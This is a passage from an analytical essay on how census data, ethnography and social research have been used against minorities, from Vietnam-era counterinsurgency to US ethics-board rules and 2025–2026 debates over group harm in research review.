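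Anderson and Seltzer have the stronger argument, because an official can often tell from a request which kind of use is likely. When a law enforcement agency requests a table of only one ethnic group by postal code, officials should at least ask about its purpose before sending it.

Prewitt proposed a different ground for refusal, which he called mission harm. He argued that because the bureau depends on public cooperation, its director should refuse any request that would make people unwilling to answer the census. He thought the bureau should have refused the Department of Homeland Security's request for this reason. Habermann came to agree that a director might sometimes have to refuse on this ground. But the test protects a group only if its members or their sympathisers can damage the census by not answering. It would have done little for Japanese Americans in early 1942, when the next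 census was eight years away and the government was about to put them in camps.

Both approaches are also limited because the Arab American figures were already public. If the bureau had declined to compile them, customs officials could have done it themselves. Trewin opposed giving some customers tables that others could not have, because it would create suspicion. He preferred to agree in advance, with the groups concerned, how much detail to publish for everyone. Australia does this by withholding religion and ethnicity for its smallest census areas, although its statisticians can still use those records to build figures for larger areas. Of the remedies proposed, this comes closest to addressing the search problem, because it removes the local counts that guide a search.

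### What coarser tables cost

The same local counts are also useful to minorities. Suppose politicians draw an electoral boundary through the middle of the three blocks in the example, leaving the minority too small on either side to elect anyone. Lawyers need block counts to show this, because a district total doesn't show where the minority lives or whether the line divides it. American lawyers have long used census data in this way to enforce the Voting Rights Act, the 1965 law against racial discrimination in elections. A clinic deciding where to send interpreters, by contrast, can often manage with neighbourhood figures.

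Trewin found that Australia's ethnic councils strongly supported detailed census data because they used it themselves. In the United States, the National Asian Pacific American Legal Consortium protested against the Arab American tables, but it had run a national campaign to get Asian Americans to answer the census. It objected to the Census Bureau helping a security agency, and asked for strict criteria with a presumption against such help.

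How detailed the public tables should be depends partly on the government. Where courts protect minorities and electoral boundaries are in dispute, block-level counts probably do more good than harm. If a state is already rounding people up, its victims are unlikely to gain much from using the tables in court. But a statistical office cannot withdraw figures once it has published them, and the American government changed its treatment of Japanese Americans within months.

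### Maps for HIV programmes

Health researchers face a similar choice when they map the places where gay men or sex workers meet. HIV programmes use such maps to decide where to offer tests and condoms. In countries that punish gay sex or sex work, the police could use them to plan raids. The World Health Organization and UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on AIDS, warn of this danger in their guidelines and call for strict protection of the locations. A programme can give the exact sites to the outreach workers who need them and publish only estimates for a town or district.

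Trewin rejected this kind of selective release for a census, but it makes more sense here, because nobody needs the address of a particular bar to judge whether a city spends enough on HIV prevention. A map of venues is also more dangerous than a block count, because police can use it to find places where most of the people present may belong to the group. Removing the venues' names would not help if the map still showed their locations.

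### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

American law now protects individual census answers more firmly than it did in 1943. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) confirms that the bureau may use these answers only for statistical purposes. Anderson (2022), in *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses*, traces most of the change to a 1976 act that removed most of the bureau's remaining authority to release individual answers. Congress could reverse these protections, as it set aside confidentiality in both world wars.

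The main recent disputes over data and immigration enforcement have concerned administrative records rather than the census. In April 2025, for example, the Treasury agreed to let immigration officers request addresses from tax files. In January 2026, the Census Bureau deleted a regulation that prohibited using personal information from old census records to anyone's detriment. The change was less alarming than it looked because, as The Census Project's *Rule Change on Furnishing Personal Census Data* (2026) explains, the regulation merely quoted a statute that remains in force.

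A larger dispute is about disclosure control itself. On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department banned the bureau from adding noise to its statistics. The order, which the privacy researcher Desfontaines reproduces in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes coarser categories the preferred method and suppression a last resort. Bureau officials said noise was hard to explain to users and that the department had chosen to put accuracy first. Desfontaines objects that banning a method does not remove the conflict between detail and privacy.

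In *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) expect the bureau to publish less detailed data for drawing electoral districts after the 2030 census. The last such file without noise dates from 1980. It had less information on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block-level figures for only some areas. Coarser tables would make it harder to find the streets where a minority lives, as in the 40-block example, but also harder to prove that a district boundary divides them.

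Jarosz and colleagues also report that, under leaked plans for 2030, race and ethnicity would be dropped from the census form, with the order given as a reason. Without the question, nobody could use the census to make a new version of the 1942 maps. But the government could still look for people in its other files, such as tax records, and minorities would lose the only nationwide block-by-block count by race.

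## Ethnography used in counterinsurgency, from Vietnam to Afghanistan

In 1948 Georges Condominas, a 27-year-old French ethnographer, went to live in Sar Luk, a Mnong Gar village in Vietnam's Central Highlands. He meant to study the village through a whole farming year, according to the Musée du quai Branly's *We Have Eaten the Forest*. His book, published in French in 1957, is also called *We Have Eaten the Forest*. He took the title from the villagers, who, as Thanh Anh explains in *Beyond the Neutral Gaze* (2026), named each year after the patch of forest they cleared and burned for their crops.

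In a 1972 speech, Condominas charged that the CIA had translated his book *We Have Eaten the Forest* without his permission and given it to the US Army's Special Forces, the Green Berets, who were arming highlanders against communist guerrillas at the time. The Kirkus review of the book recounts the charge and adds that the Department of Commerce took responsibility for the translation.

Condominas had written about the villagers as individuals, including the leading holy man, the holy man's brother and adversary (the canton chief), and a villager caught in incest. An officer could learn from the book who held authority in Sar Luk and who opposed whom. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, had the villagers driven from their valley and resettled in Special Forces camps, so soldiers who read the book may have had direct power over the people in it. But soldiers who ran a camp could also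 question its residents, which makes it hard to tell how much capability the book added.

Price (2016), in *Cold War Anthropology*, calls work like this "dual use" anthropology, a term he borrows from the physical sciences.

### Hickey's list of leaders

The Special Forces knew very little about the highlanders when they arrived in late 1961. As Salemink found in *Beyond Complicity and Naiveté* (1999), they had the practical knowledge of one American volunteer, a 1957 report by the anthropologist Gerald Hickey and a US government brochure that called the highlanders lazy and "anarchical". They needed better information, but many officers despised the people who produced it. When Special Forces men objected in 1965 to an order that sent troops from one highland people, the Rhadé, to open a road in another's territory, headquarters told them to stop bringing up "anthropological crap".

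The CIA was more interested, at least in facts it could use. In early 1963 four junior Rhadé officials told its agents a myth in which the ancestors of every highland clan climbed out of a hole in the ground one at a time, in order of rank. By this ranking, Y Bham Enuol, who led the movement for highland autonomy, belonged to the most senior clan. The agents concluded that nobody could simply replace him as leader. They learned this from conversation, not from a published ethnography. By 1966 the CIA also had its own biographical sketches of 117 highland leaders.

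Hickey spent much of the war in Vietnam, partly for RAND, a research organisation that worked for the American military. In 1982, seven years after the war ended, he published *Free in the Forest*, a history of the highlands. It listed 100 highland leaders with their ethnic group, approximate year of birth and religion. Vietnam's communist government was still fighting FULRO, an armed movement for highland autonomy. According to Price, who relies on Salemink's later research, security officials began to arrest everyone the book mentioned when it reached Vietnam. A Vietnamese ethnologist intervened, and the officials gradually released those they had arrested. Salemink eventually told Hickey what had happened, and Hickey was "very upset".

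This is much clearer evidence of harm than the translation of Condominas's book, because the arrests followed the list. The list would have added little to what the CIA knew, but the new government evidently lacked some of the names or had not connected them with the movement. Hickey had worked with one side in the war, and the other side used his book. He could have left out anyone still living in Vietnam and kept nearly all his history.

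### Secret research, from Camelot to Thailand

American anthropologists argued far more about secret work for their own government than about books. The first large scandal was Project Camelot, a study of insurgency that the US Army and the Defense Department sponsored in 1964 and 1965 through a research office at American University in Washington. Social scientists, including anthropologists, were to work on it in Latin America. Wolf and Jorgensen, two American anthropologists, wrote in 1970 that the project had little to do with science and had badly damaged the credibility of North American researchers in the region.

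The American Anthropological Association, the main professional body in the United States, condemned the project. In a broader 1967 statement, reprinted in *Past AAA Statements on Ethics*, its members declared that "constraint, deception, and secrecy have no place in science." The association wrote that it had good reason to believe some anthropologists had used their profession as a cover for gathering intelligence, and it told universities and scholars to keep out of such work.

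Three years later the association had to apply these words to its own members. In March 1970 an antiwar student group gave documents copied from a California anthropologist's private files to Wolf, who chaired the association's ethics committee, and Jorgensen, who sat on it. The documents included a 1967 proposal from the American Institutes for Research, a contractor in Pittsburgh, to measure which social and economic programmes best prevented insurgency in Thailand. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid more than a million dollars for the study. One passage of the proposal discussed how to make villagers respond to an offer of food in return for services. If the offer was too weak an incentive, planners could probably strengthen it "by burning the crops".

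Wolf and Jorgensen also described papers from a proposed Tribal Data Center in Chiang Mai, in northern Thailand. Its organisers had asked scholars to send in raw data on hill villages. A sample card had 19 entries, including the village's map coordinates, the names of its headman and other influential people, and the weapons it held. The organisers had invited the scholars to a meeting along with the Thai police and intelligence services.

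Wolf and Jorgensen thought that anthropologists did not normally collect most of the information needed to fill in the card. But Linda Jones, who lived in Chiang Mai while her husband, the anthropologist Delmos Jones, did fieldwork nearby, told Price she remembered anthropologists commonly reporting a village's location, its population and the names of its leaders. If she was right, a clerk could have filled in several of the card's entries from a university library.

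In May 1970 the ethics committee announced that anthropologists were taking part in large counterinsurgency programmes whose effects should gravely concern the association. The executive board reprimanded Wolf and Jorgensen for exceeding the committee's powers, and both resigned from it. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the association's then president defended the reprimand on the grounds that they had used their committee titles when commenting publicly on the documents. The quarrel split the profession. Margaret Mead, the best-known anthropologist in the country, had led opposition to militarism within the association in the early 1960s, but now defended colleagues who had worked on counterinsurgency.

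### Whether to stop publishing

Delmos Jones studied villages of the Lahu, a hill people in Thailand, for his doctorate and returned in 1970 for more fieldwork. One evening in a Chiang Mai hotel, an American told him about an ARPA programme that collected information on the hill tribes. When Jones showed no interest in helping, the man said it didn't matter, because the programme had already computerised and indexed all of Jones's papers and notes. Price heard this story from Linda Jones almost four decades later. Jones cut the trip short after about five months and left the country with his family.

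In a 1971 article, Jones argued that who funded a scholar might matter less than the political situation in which the scholar worked. He wrote that even anthropologists who had done independent research in Thailand had helped the government control the hill peoples, so "we might as well have taken ARPA's money". He urged colleagues to stop both research and publication where the situation called for it, and he withheld his own findings.

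Condominas thought this went too far, even though the Special Forces had used his own work. He accepted that armies could exploit ethnography in ways ethnographers never intended. But he accused anthropologists of exaggerating both how well soldiers could understand a study of village life and how easily an officer who did understand it could persuade an army to act on it. He admitted that population figures might help the police, but said a local border sergeant could collect those.

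The scornful reply from headquarters about the road supports Condominas's second point, but Hickey's later list is a counterexample to it. Security officials used the list without needing to understand highland society or persuade anyone of the value of anthropology, because police can use a list of names as it stands. Condominas's argument probably holds for the subtler parts of an ethnography, such as its account of ritual or marriage, but not for plain facts such as names.

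Price's practical objection is that universities hire and promote people who publish, so scholars who followed Jones's advice would lose their places to scholars who ignored it. This suggests that few people would take the advice without support from their universities, though it does not show that the advice was wrong.

### What the 1971 principles left open

In May 1971 the association adopted its *Principles of Professional Responsibility*. An earlier draft had met strong resistance. Some members had compared the proposed code to methods of control in Nazi Germany, and others had called the ethics committee the "Censorship Committee".

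The American Anthropological Association has published the principles with amendments up to 1986. Under these, anthropologists' "paramount responsibility is to those they study", and when interests conflict, "these individuals must come first". The association also banned secret research and secret reports to sponsors, and said anthropologists should not "communicate findings secretly to some and withhold them from others".

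The ban was a sensible answer to the Thai documents. If researchers must publish whatever they give a sponsor, outsiders can see what an army is asking for and object. But the ban doesn't prevent harm from open publication, and Condominas's and Hickey's books were both published openly. Under the principles, an anthropologist who learns which families in a village feed the rebels must not tell the army in a private report. If she puts the same fact in a journal article, the army can read it there, and so can the secret police of the next government.

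The association had recognised this danger long before, warning in a 1948 resolution on freedom of publication that "indiscretion in publication may harm informants or groups". The 1971 principles also included a duty to reflect on the foreseeable effects of publication on "the general population being studied", which covers group harm. But researchers cannot foresee every effect, and in 1957 Condominas could hardly have expected American soldiers to read a French account of Sar Luk.

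Anthropologists could obey both rules by following the association's advice to avoid any research whose results they could not safely publish. But an ethnographer often discovers the dangerous facts only after months in a village, and must then either publish them or withhold them. Since the association called the duty to the people studied paramount, the better reading of the rules is that an anthropologist may withhold a fact from everyone, but may not give it to a sponsor while withholding it from the public.

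### The Human Terrain System

The argument about secrecy resumed over the Human Terrain System, a US Army programme that ran from 2007 to 2014. It attached social scientists to military units in Iraq and Afghanistan to advise commanders on the local population. Concern about this and similar programmes led the association to propose new rules on secrecy, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported in *The Ethics of a Code for Anthropologists* (2008).

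The American Anthropological Association's executive board criticised the US Army's Human Terrain System in 2007. It doubted that people in a war zone could freely refuse to talk to researchers who worked with soldiers, and it feared that commanders would use the answers to choose targets. In 2009 a commission appointed by the association concluded that research under these conditions was not a legitimate exercise of anthropology.

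Supporters replied that the programme reduced violence. A commander who knows that two families are fighting over a well is less likely to mistake their feud for an insurgency, and some officers credited the teams with a drop in fighting. The argument deserves weight, because soldiers who know nothing about the people around them also kill civilians. But fighting may have dropped for other reasons, and testing the claim would require comparing similar districts with and without a team.

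The defence also depends on commanders acting on the advice, and Hickey's career gives little reason to expect that they will. In 1962 he and a colleague, John Donnell, studied the Strategic Hamlet Program, which moved South Vietnamese villagers into fortified settlements. Some farmers had to give 45 to 90 days of labour to build them. Hickey and Donnell did not oppose the forced moves, but they warned that farmers would turn against the programme unless it soon improved their lives, and they recommended more compensation. Hickey later complained that the authorities had suppressed or ignored the work. Price concludes that Hickey's good intentions mostly eased his own conscience while the military got what it needed.

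Condominas's experience in Vietnam cannot settle what happened in Afghanistan, but his doubts are relevant there too, and they are awkward for both sides. An army too rigid to use ethnography against a population is probably also too rigid to use it to spare one. If an army can use it, the researcher has no control over the purpose. A commander who learns about a feud over a well, for example, can mediate or can recruit one family to inform on the other.

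### The current code

The American Anthropological Association changed its code after the dispute. The *AAA Ethics Code 2009* states that duties to the people studied "can supersede the goal of seeking new knowledge" and can lead an anthropologist to abandon a project. The code now in force (American Anthropological Association, 2012) keeps this idea under the heading "Do No Harm". In it, the association asks anthropologists to weigh both direct harm and the "inadvertent impacts of their work".

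The association's position on publication has changed more since 1971. It still says anthropologists should share their results promptly, but it now recognises that results are open to "unintended uses" and that information released to a few people tends to spread. It concludes that "preventing dissemination may sometimes be the most ethical decision." This comes much closer to the problem that Condominas and Hickey faced, and it gives some official backing to Jones, who had withheld his findings four decades earlier.

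The association relaxed some of its rules in return. Duties to the people studied, once "paramount", are now "usually primary". It also dropped its flat ban on secret research. It still condemns research that deceives participants about its sponsor or purpose, but it says classified work "raises ethical questions", which the anthropologist must resolve by applying the code's principles. An anthropologist who wants to work for an army can therefore make a stronger case under the code than in 1971.

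No one enforces the code either. In 1971 the association left open the possibility that colleagues would investigate a member and take measures, but it now states in the preamble to its *Principles of Professional Responsibility* that it does not adjudicate claims of unethical behaviour. In practice, the author decides what to publish, along with any editor or ethics board that asks about it.

### Disguise, omission and delay

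Anthropologists can publish and still limit how much a hostile reader learns, usually by using false names and locations, omitting details or delaying publication. Each of these methods makes it harder for other scholars to check the work.

False names are the most common safeguard. The association has long accepted them, but in 1971 it also told anthropologists to warn informants that anonymity might fail. It fails easily in a village. A soldier who visited Sar Luk could recognise Aang-of-the-Drooping-Eyelid and Kröng-the-Stutterer, two of the people in Condominas's book, even if they had been given new names. Any neighbour could point out the holy man. False names make verification harder, because another scholar cannot find the speaker to confirm a quotation or notice that the same person appears in two different studies.

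Changing the location protects a whole village, which false names alone cannot do. It also prevents a second ethnographer from going back to check the first one's findings, and anthropologists have often learned a good deal from such return visits. A false location can spoil the analysis too. If an author blames a village's poverty on its distance from a market, readers need to know where the village is to judge the claim. If the invented details happen to fit a real village, the police may go there instead.

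Omission is safer, because nobody can extract from a book what the author left out. But readers cannot tell whether the author dropped a fact to protect someone or because it contradicted the argument. An author can reduce this suspicion by saying what is missing. Salemink says that he recorded 84 interviews with officials and residents in the Central Highlands, and that he will not disclose who or where his informants were, for their protection. Readers therefore know how much evidence he had and why he withheld the details, though nobody can check a particular interview.

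Delaying publication keeps the text complete, so in the end it sacrifices the least. But in the meantime, witnesses die, villages change, and the people studied cannot use the findings to defend themselves. Delay also helps only if the danger passes, and an author can seldom know when it will. Condominas published eight years after his fieldwork, and the Special Forces arrived four years after that. Hickey's list came out seven years after the war, while the new government was still hunting the movement to which many highland leaders had belonged.

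An author can recover some of what these methods lose by depositing the real names and places in an archive open only to approved scholars. The association advises in *Protect and Preserve Your Records* that the reasons for preserving records ordinarily outweigh the reasons for destroying them to protect confidentiality. But a court may order an archive to open its files, and an army may get hold of field notes without asking, as Jones learned in Chiang Mai. For people like the leaders on Hickey's list, the safest course may be never to write down their names.

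## The US rule that keeps ethics boards from weighing later uses

An anthropologist at an American university who wanted to live in a village like Sar Luk today would usually need an ethics board's approval first. The board would ask whether villagers could freely refuse to talk and whether the field notes would be stored securely. But under the Common Rule, a set of regulations shared by many federal agencies, it should not consider what an army might do with the finished book. The rule applies to research on people that those agencies fund, conduct or regulate.

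### What the rule excludes

Before a board approves a study, it must find that the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The current text of eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) adds that when a board assesses risks, it should leave out any "possible long-range effects" of putting the study's findings to use. Its only example is "the possible effects of the research on public policy".

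A board can therefore count the value of knowledge in a study's favour but not the harm it might do. Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, notes that the rule refers to the "importance" of knowledge, not its benefits. Dangerous knowledge can be very important, so a finding that would help a secret police force could make a study look more worthwhile.

Suppose a sociologist plans to interview members of a banned church about how they find places to worship. The board can consider the risk that the police will seize the recordings and arrest the people interviewed. It can insist on false names and encrypted files, because the rules require adequate protection of privacy, and it can check that the consent form describes any foreseeable risk to participants. But suppose the published article reveals that congregations meet above restaurants on weekday mornings, and the police use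 this information to raid churches whose members never met the sociologist. Under the rule, the board should not consider this danger, both because it comes from applying the findings and because it falls on people outside the study.

The rule is less clear when the police might use the article against the interviewees themselves. Hausman reads it as excluding every risk that comes from a study's findings, even risks to participants. The word "long-range" makes this reading doubtful, because an arrest a month after publication is hardly a long-range effect, and the person arrested is a research subject. A cautious board could probably count the arrest as a risk, though the rules don't define "long-range".

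Many studies that could help a persecuting government never get a full review. The rules cover only living people, and only if the researcher deals with them directly or uses private information or samples that someone could readily trace to them. The rules usually don't cover published census tables or anonymised DNA. Surveys and interviews with adults are generally exempt if nobody can readily identify the participants from the researcher's records. Historical scholarship about particular individuals does not count as research under the rules, so Hickey could probably publish his list of highland leaders today without asking a board.

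The sentence on long-range effects applies only to boards, so other university officials are free to consider later uses. They may turn down a project that the board has approved, although they can't approve one that it has rejected. Universities also have more freedom over research without federal money. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, report that by 2006 at least 174 institutions had chosen not to apply the federal rules to such research.

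### How the exclusion entered the rules

The first federal regulations, issued in 1974, had no such exclusion (National Academies Press, *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*). That year Congress set up a national commission to study research on human subjects, including the work of ethics boards. In its report on the boards, published in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), the commission held that researchers should not be the sole judges of their own studies, because their interest in the results could conflict with their subjects' welfare. It preferred local boards to a national one because local boards would know the conditions in which the research took place.

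In 1983 Robert Schwartz, a law professor, described the dispute over policy experiments that led to the exclusion. A policy experiment tests a change in a public programme on the people who depend on it. In the 1970s, for example, Georgia tested charging patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for the poor, part of the cost of some services. Patients sued, and in 1976 a federal court ruled in *Crane v. Mathews* that the scheme was research on human subjects and needed a board's review.

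A board reviewing a trial of charges for doctor's visits can easily end up voting on the policy. If a patient skips a visit during the trial because she can't afford the charge, the experiment has harmed her, and the board should take that into account. The rule excludes harm to patients in other states that later introduce charges because of the results, since that harm comes from applying the knowledge. Without this exclusion, a board member who opposed charges could vote against the trial just to keep supporters of charges from getting evidence.

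In August 1979 the department proposed that boards ignore all "possible effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The final rules of January 1981 added the word "long-range" and the example about public policy. These changes narrowed the exclusion on paper, and they suggest that the drafters were thinking about arguments over welfare or schools rather than police raids. The 1981 rules also dropped the 1979 draft's separate exemption for large studies of social or economic change. By 1991, when other federal agencies adopted the rules, they exempted officially approved studies of public benefit programmes and still contained the exclusion.

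*How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, a history based on the government's archives, found that officials did think about the social sciences, "just not very hard". They worried sincerely about participants, especially about invasions of their privacy. Nothing in the wording they chose suggests that they had considered whether a government might use social research to persecute a group.

### The Havasupai blood samples

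The best-known American case of harm to a group through research on its members involves the Havasupai, a people of several hundred who live in the Grand Canyon and have very high rates of diabetes. Between 1990 and 1994, about 100 of them gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University. Many understood that the research was about diabetes, but the consent form covered behavioural and medical disorders in general.

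Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors from Asia. The Havasupai believe their people originated in the canyon, and tribal leaders linked this origin to the tribe's rights over the land. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of this research at a doctoral student's presentation. The tribe banned the university's researchers from its reservation and sued, as did some of its members. In 2010 the university settled, agreeing to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood. No court decided whether the researchers had acted wrongly.

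A board could have prevented part of this harm under the existing rules by asking whether people worried about diabetes understood such a broad consent form, or by requiring new consent before anyone used their blood to study schizophrenia.

Better consent would not have solved the whole problem. A finding about where the Havasupai came from, or how often relatives had children together, concerns every member of the tribe, including those who gave no blood. If 99 people agree to take part and one refuses, researchers can still publish a result that applies to all 100. Because this harm comes from the findings, the rule arguably keeps ethics boards from weighing it. Nobody used the Havasupai research for persecution, but a state that wanted to recognise members of a minority by their DNA could exploit the same gap, since it would need samples from only some of them.

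Officials later proposed requiring consent for new research on stored samples, even those with the names removed. *Our Theater of Anonymity* links the proposal to publicity about the misuse of samples, including uses that went against donors' cultural beliefs. The current rules still do not cover samples whose donors the researcher cannot readily identify. They do require consent forms to disclose whether other researchers might use the samples once the names are removed, which helps donors decide but gives their relatives and neighbours no say.

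Tribes have another protection, because the federal rules leave tribal laws in force if they protect people further. A tribe can also require its own review of a study at several universities that would otherwise need approval from only one board. A tribal board can therefore consider how a finding would affect the tribe as a whole. Most persecuted minorities have no government of their own that could pass such a law.

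### The 2025 debate over group harm

In February 2025 the *American Journal of Bioethics* published a debate about whether to revise the Common Rule. In the opening article, *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research*, Chapman, Quinn and Natri (2025) argued that boards should systematically consider possible harm to groups, and that participants should hear about it before they consent.

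Chapman and colleagues also wanted to reconsider when boards may waive consent. At present, a waiver must not harm "the rights and welfare of the subjects", which doesn't mention anyone else. This matters for large databases, where researchers often ask for a waiver because they can't contact thousands of people. They did not settle on a new rule, but called for more research and public discussion first.

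*Beyond Individual Consent* (2025), one of 15 commentaries on the article, called the case for reform compelling. Another, *Research and Reasons* (2025), defended the exclusion.

Hausman, a philosopher, had defended the exclusion in detail in 2007. He accepted that findings can seriously harm people outside a study and that somebody should protect them, but he thought ethics boards were the wrong bodies to do it. A board belongs to a single university, represents few of the people whom a finding might affect, and has no way to coordinate its decisions with other boards. He also argued that people at risk should have some say in how society regulates research. Because outsiders cannot refuse to take part, as participants can, he thought protecting them required policies made by representative institutions.

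Hausman's most practical objection is that dangerous findings often come from research without human subjects. The Amsterdam map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents, for example, used existing records, and a study of that kind might never reach a board. This shows that boards could not deal with the whole problem, but it does not explain why a board already reading the plan for the study of the banned church should ignore the most serious danger in it.

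Relying on representative institutions, as Hausman suggests, would also do little for a minority persecuted by its own government. He acknowledged that the institutions he wanted did not yet exist, and nearly two decades later the United States still has no general system for reviewing how social research is used after it is done.

One of his own examples suggests a compromise. Doctors at the University of Wisconsin wanted to transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient until a human liver became available. The patient had little to lose, but the operation might have introduced a new disease into the human population. The board confined itself to the patient's interests only after hearing that other people had been alerted to the wider danger. A board worried about later uses could similarly refer a study to university officials, who already have the power to stop it. This would work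 only if the officials understood the danger and were willing to act.

Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, agreed with Chapman and colleagues that researchers should prevent group harm, but did not want to give ethics boards more work. They described them as overburdened, short of resources and poorly trained, and doubted that boards could foresee the wider consequences of research. They also pointed out that the group at risk can be hard to identify, especially when an analysis of a large dataset creates a new category.

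Another of their objections to relying on consent forms was that refusing to take part does not protect anyone from a harm to the whole group. The Havasupai case supports this objection. A warning might still be worthwhile, because if enough people refused, the researchers might have to abandon the study. But many genetic questions can be answered with a modest number of volunteers.

They see researchers as the main safeguard, because only researchers are involved at every stage. They want universities to reward ethical conduct in promotions, and favour schemes such as Stanford's, in which other academics help researchers think about possible harms before they receive a grant. The 1978 commission started from almost the opposite premise, that researchers should not judge their own work alone. Hickey published the names even though he had good intentions and knew the highlands well. An outside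 reader with no stake in the book might have asked whether it needed them. The proposal therefore depends on how much influence the outside advisers have, because a researcher who disagrees with their advice can ignore it.

Chapman and her co-authors (2025) replied in March, in *Wanted, but Elusive*, that their main goal had been to start a discussion about what, if anything, to do about group harm. As the title suggests, the exchange produced no agreed solution.

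### Whether the rule is unique to the United States

Waeiss and colleagues write that the United States is the only country whose rules prohibit ethics boards from considering the later consequences of research. Confirming this would require comparing the rules of every country that has such boards, but the available evidence mostly fits the claim. Hausman found that the 2002 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences partly addressed risks to people outside a study. In Australia, a genomics expert interviewed for *Empowering human research ethics committees to review genomics applications* thought that researchers should include a plan for dealing with group harms in their ethics application. Review bodies in Europe also consider misuse.

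But the American rule also covers federally funded research abroad, so a board in another country may have to follow it when it reviews a project with American money. Foreign laws that give people more protection still apply, and an American agency can accept another country's procedures if they protect participants at least as well. The claim is therefore more plausible about which country wrote such a rule than about where boards have to follow it.

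Even if the claim is true, a country that doesn't prohibit its boards from considering later uses may not require them to do so either, and boards without that duty may never raise the subject.

### Whether boards would use the power politically

Critics of wider powers fear that boards would use them to block research whose conclusions they disliked. The main evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Ceci, Peters and Plotkin published in 1985. They sent made-up research proposals to about 150 university ethics boards. All the proposals were for studies of discrimination in hiring, but the suspected victims differed. The politically sensitive versions concerned discrimination against minorities and women, or "reverse discrimination" against white men, while others concerned less controversial traits, such as weight and height. The proposals also differed in their ethical problems,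 and some, for example, involved deceiving participants.

The boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive proposals as the others, and often objected to the findings' possible political effects. They approved the studies of reverse discrimination less often than those of discrimination against minorities. Since the proposals were otherwise alike, differences in the treatment of participants cannot easily explain the result.

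In *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, Honeycutt and Weiss call this evidence "tentative", although they cite it to support their own criticism of boards. The experiment is four decades old and measured reactions to a single, politically controversial topic. A board that disliked research on reverse discrimination might still judge sensibly whether an article would help police find a banned church.

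The experiment appeared four years after the 1981 rules barred boards from considering effects on public policy. If the boards were reviewing the proposals under those rules, many took politics into account anyway. This is a good reason not to trust them with more discretion, but it also shows that the exclusion did not keep politics out. It may have given board members a reason to present political objections as technical ones. The experiment does not show whether allowing boards to discuss later uses would make such bias worse or easier to detect.

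Honeycutt and Weiss, who write for the free-speech organisation FIRE, describe another experiment, in which the psychologist David Levari and colleagues asked people to act as a board and judge a series of proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have approved earlier. They were not trained reviewers, so real boards may be more consistent. But proposals that could contribute to persecution are presumably rare, and a board told to look for them might gradually come to see danger in ordinary research on minorities.

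Some academics think boards already have too much discretion. In 2006 the AAUP, an association of American professors, objected to letting boards weigh the importance of a colleague's research against its risks. It said it could hardly imagine "a more obvious potential threat to academic freedom", and noted that the regulations provide no appeal against a rejection. If boards also judged what a government might do with the findings, their decisions would rest on even more speculation.

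Rebecca Tapscott, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that social science has no shared account of harm. One board member might count only arrest or violence as harm to a group, while another might include embarrassment or reputational damage. On the broadest view, a study of police brutality harms the police. A board at a state university could stop the study on those grounds, using a power meant to protect persecuted people to shield the officials who persecute them.

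### The Mudd Code and the case for narrower boards

Morris and colleagues propose the Mudd Code, ten principles for restraining ethics boards. The principles cover openness, justifying decisions about risk, and limits on how far a board should go to reduce it. They believe American boards have entered an age of "hyper-protectionism", in which review harms science far more than it benefits participants.

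Much of their evidence comes from their own experience. In 2006 Morris wanted to be a subject in his own brain-scanning experiment, with his students watching. The board at Indiana University asked how he would obtain consent from himself, and approved the plan only after the semester had ended. Jussim says the board at Rutgers regularly tells social scientists to stop studies that have no federal funding because the researchers might recruit more people than planned.

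The Academic Freedom Alliance's *AFA Releases Guidance Statement on Institutional Review Boards* (2026) endorses the Mudd Code, and four of the people who drafted the guidance also wrote the code. The organisation, which defends academics' freedom of speech and research, wants boards to deliberate openly, name their reviewers, decide on time and tie every demand to the Belmont Report, the national commission's statement of the basic principles of research ethics. It also wants each board to include a "science advocate" to speak for the value of research.

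Stories about delays and pointless questions show that boards can waste researchers' time, but not how often they do so or whether they would judge later uses badly. Honeycutt and Weiss give a more relevant example. In the late 1990s the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Melvin Guyer questioned a published case that supporters presented as proof of a recovered memory of abuse. The chair of the University of Michigan's board wrote a confidential memo that others used against the two psychologists, who faced three years of investigation before the authorities cleared them. A board with an explicit duty to prevent group harm could also have argued that their work might hurt victims of abuse as a group.

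The alliance complains that boards have begun to supervise the "political implications of research", so it would presumably oppose giving them a general power to consider later uses. But several of its proposed reforms would make a more limited version of that power safer. If reviewers had to sign their decisions and give reasons, a researcher could see whether a board had identified a real danger or merely disliked the topic. The regulations already require minutes recording the reasons for rejecting a study, but they do not require boards to offer an appeal, which would matter at least as much.

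A limited power would also partly answer Tapscott's objection. Boards would not need to agree on every kind of harm if they had to consider only whether a finding would make it substantially easier for a government to identify, arrest or attack members of a group. The board reviewing the study of the banned church could then ask the sociologist to leave out where and when congregations meet, but it could not reject the study for making the church look bad.

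## Review in the European Union, Germany and Stanford that does weigh misuse

Suppose a sociologist plans to ask 600 undocumented migrants in a large city which clinics, churches and charities they go to for help, and to publish a map of these places with the number of visitors at each. The city could use the map to decide where to open a clinic, but the immigration police could also use it to find migrants. They might arrest people who never took part in the survey, and other migrants might stop seeing a doctor for fear of arrest.

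Enforcing immigration law is not in itself persecution, but a government persecuting a group could use the same kind of map. An American ethics board should not weigh this danger, because it comes from applying the findings. The European Union, Germany's research organisations and Stanford University have set up procedures that allow reviewers to weigh it. These procedures differ in whether the sociologist has to take part and what happens if her answers are unsatisfactory.

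### European Union grants

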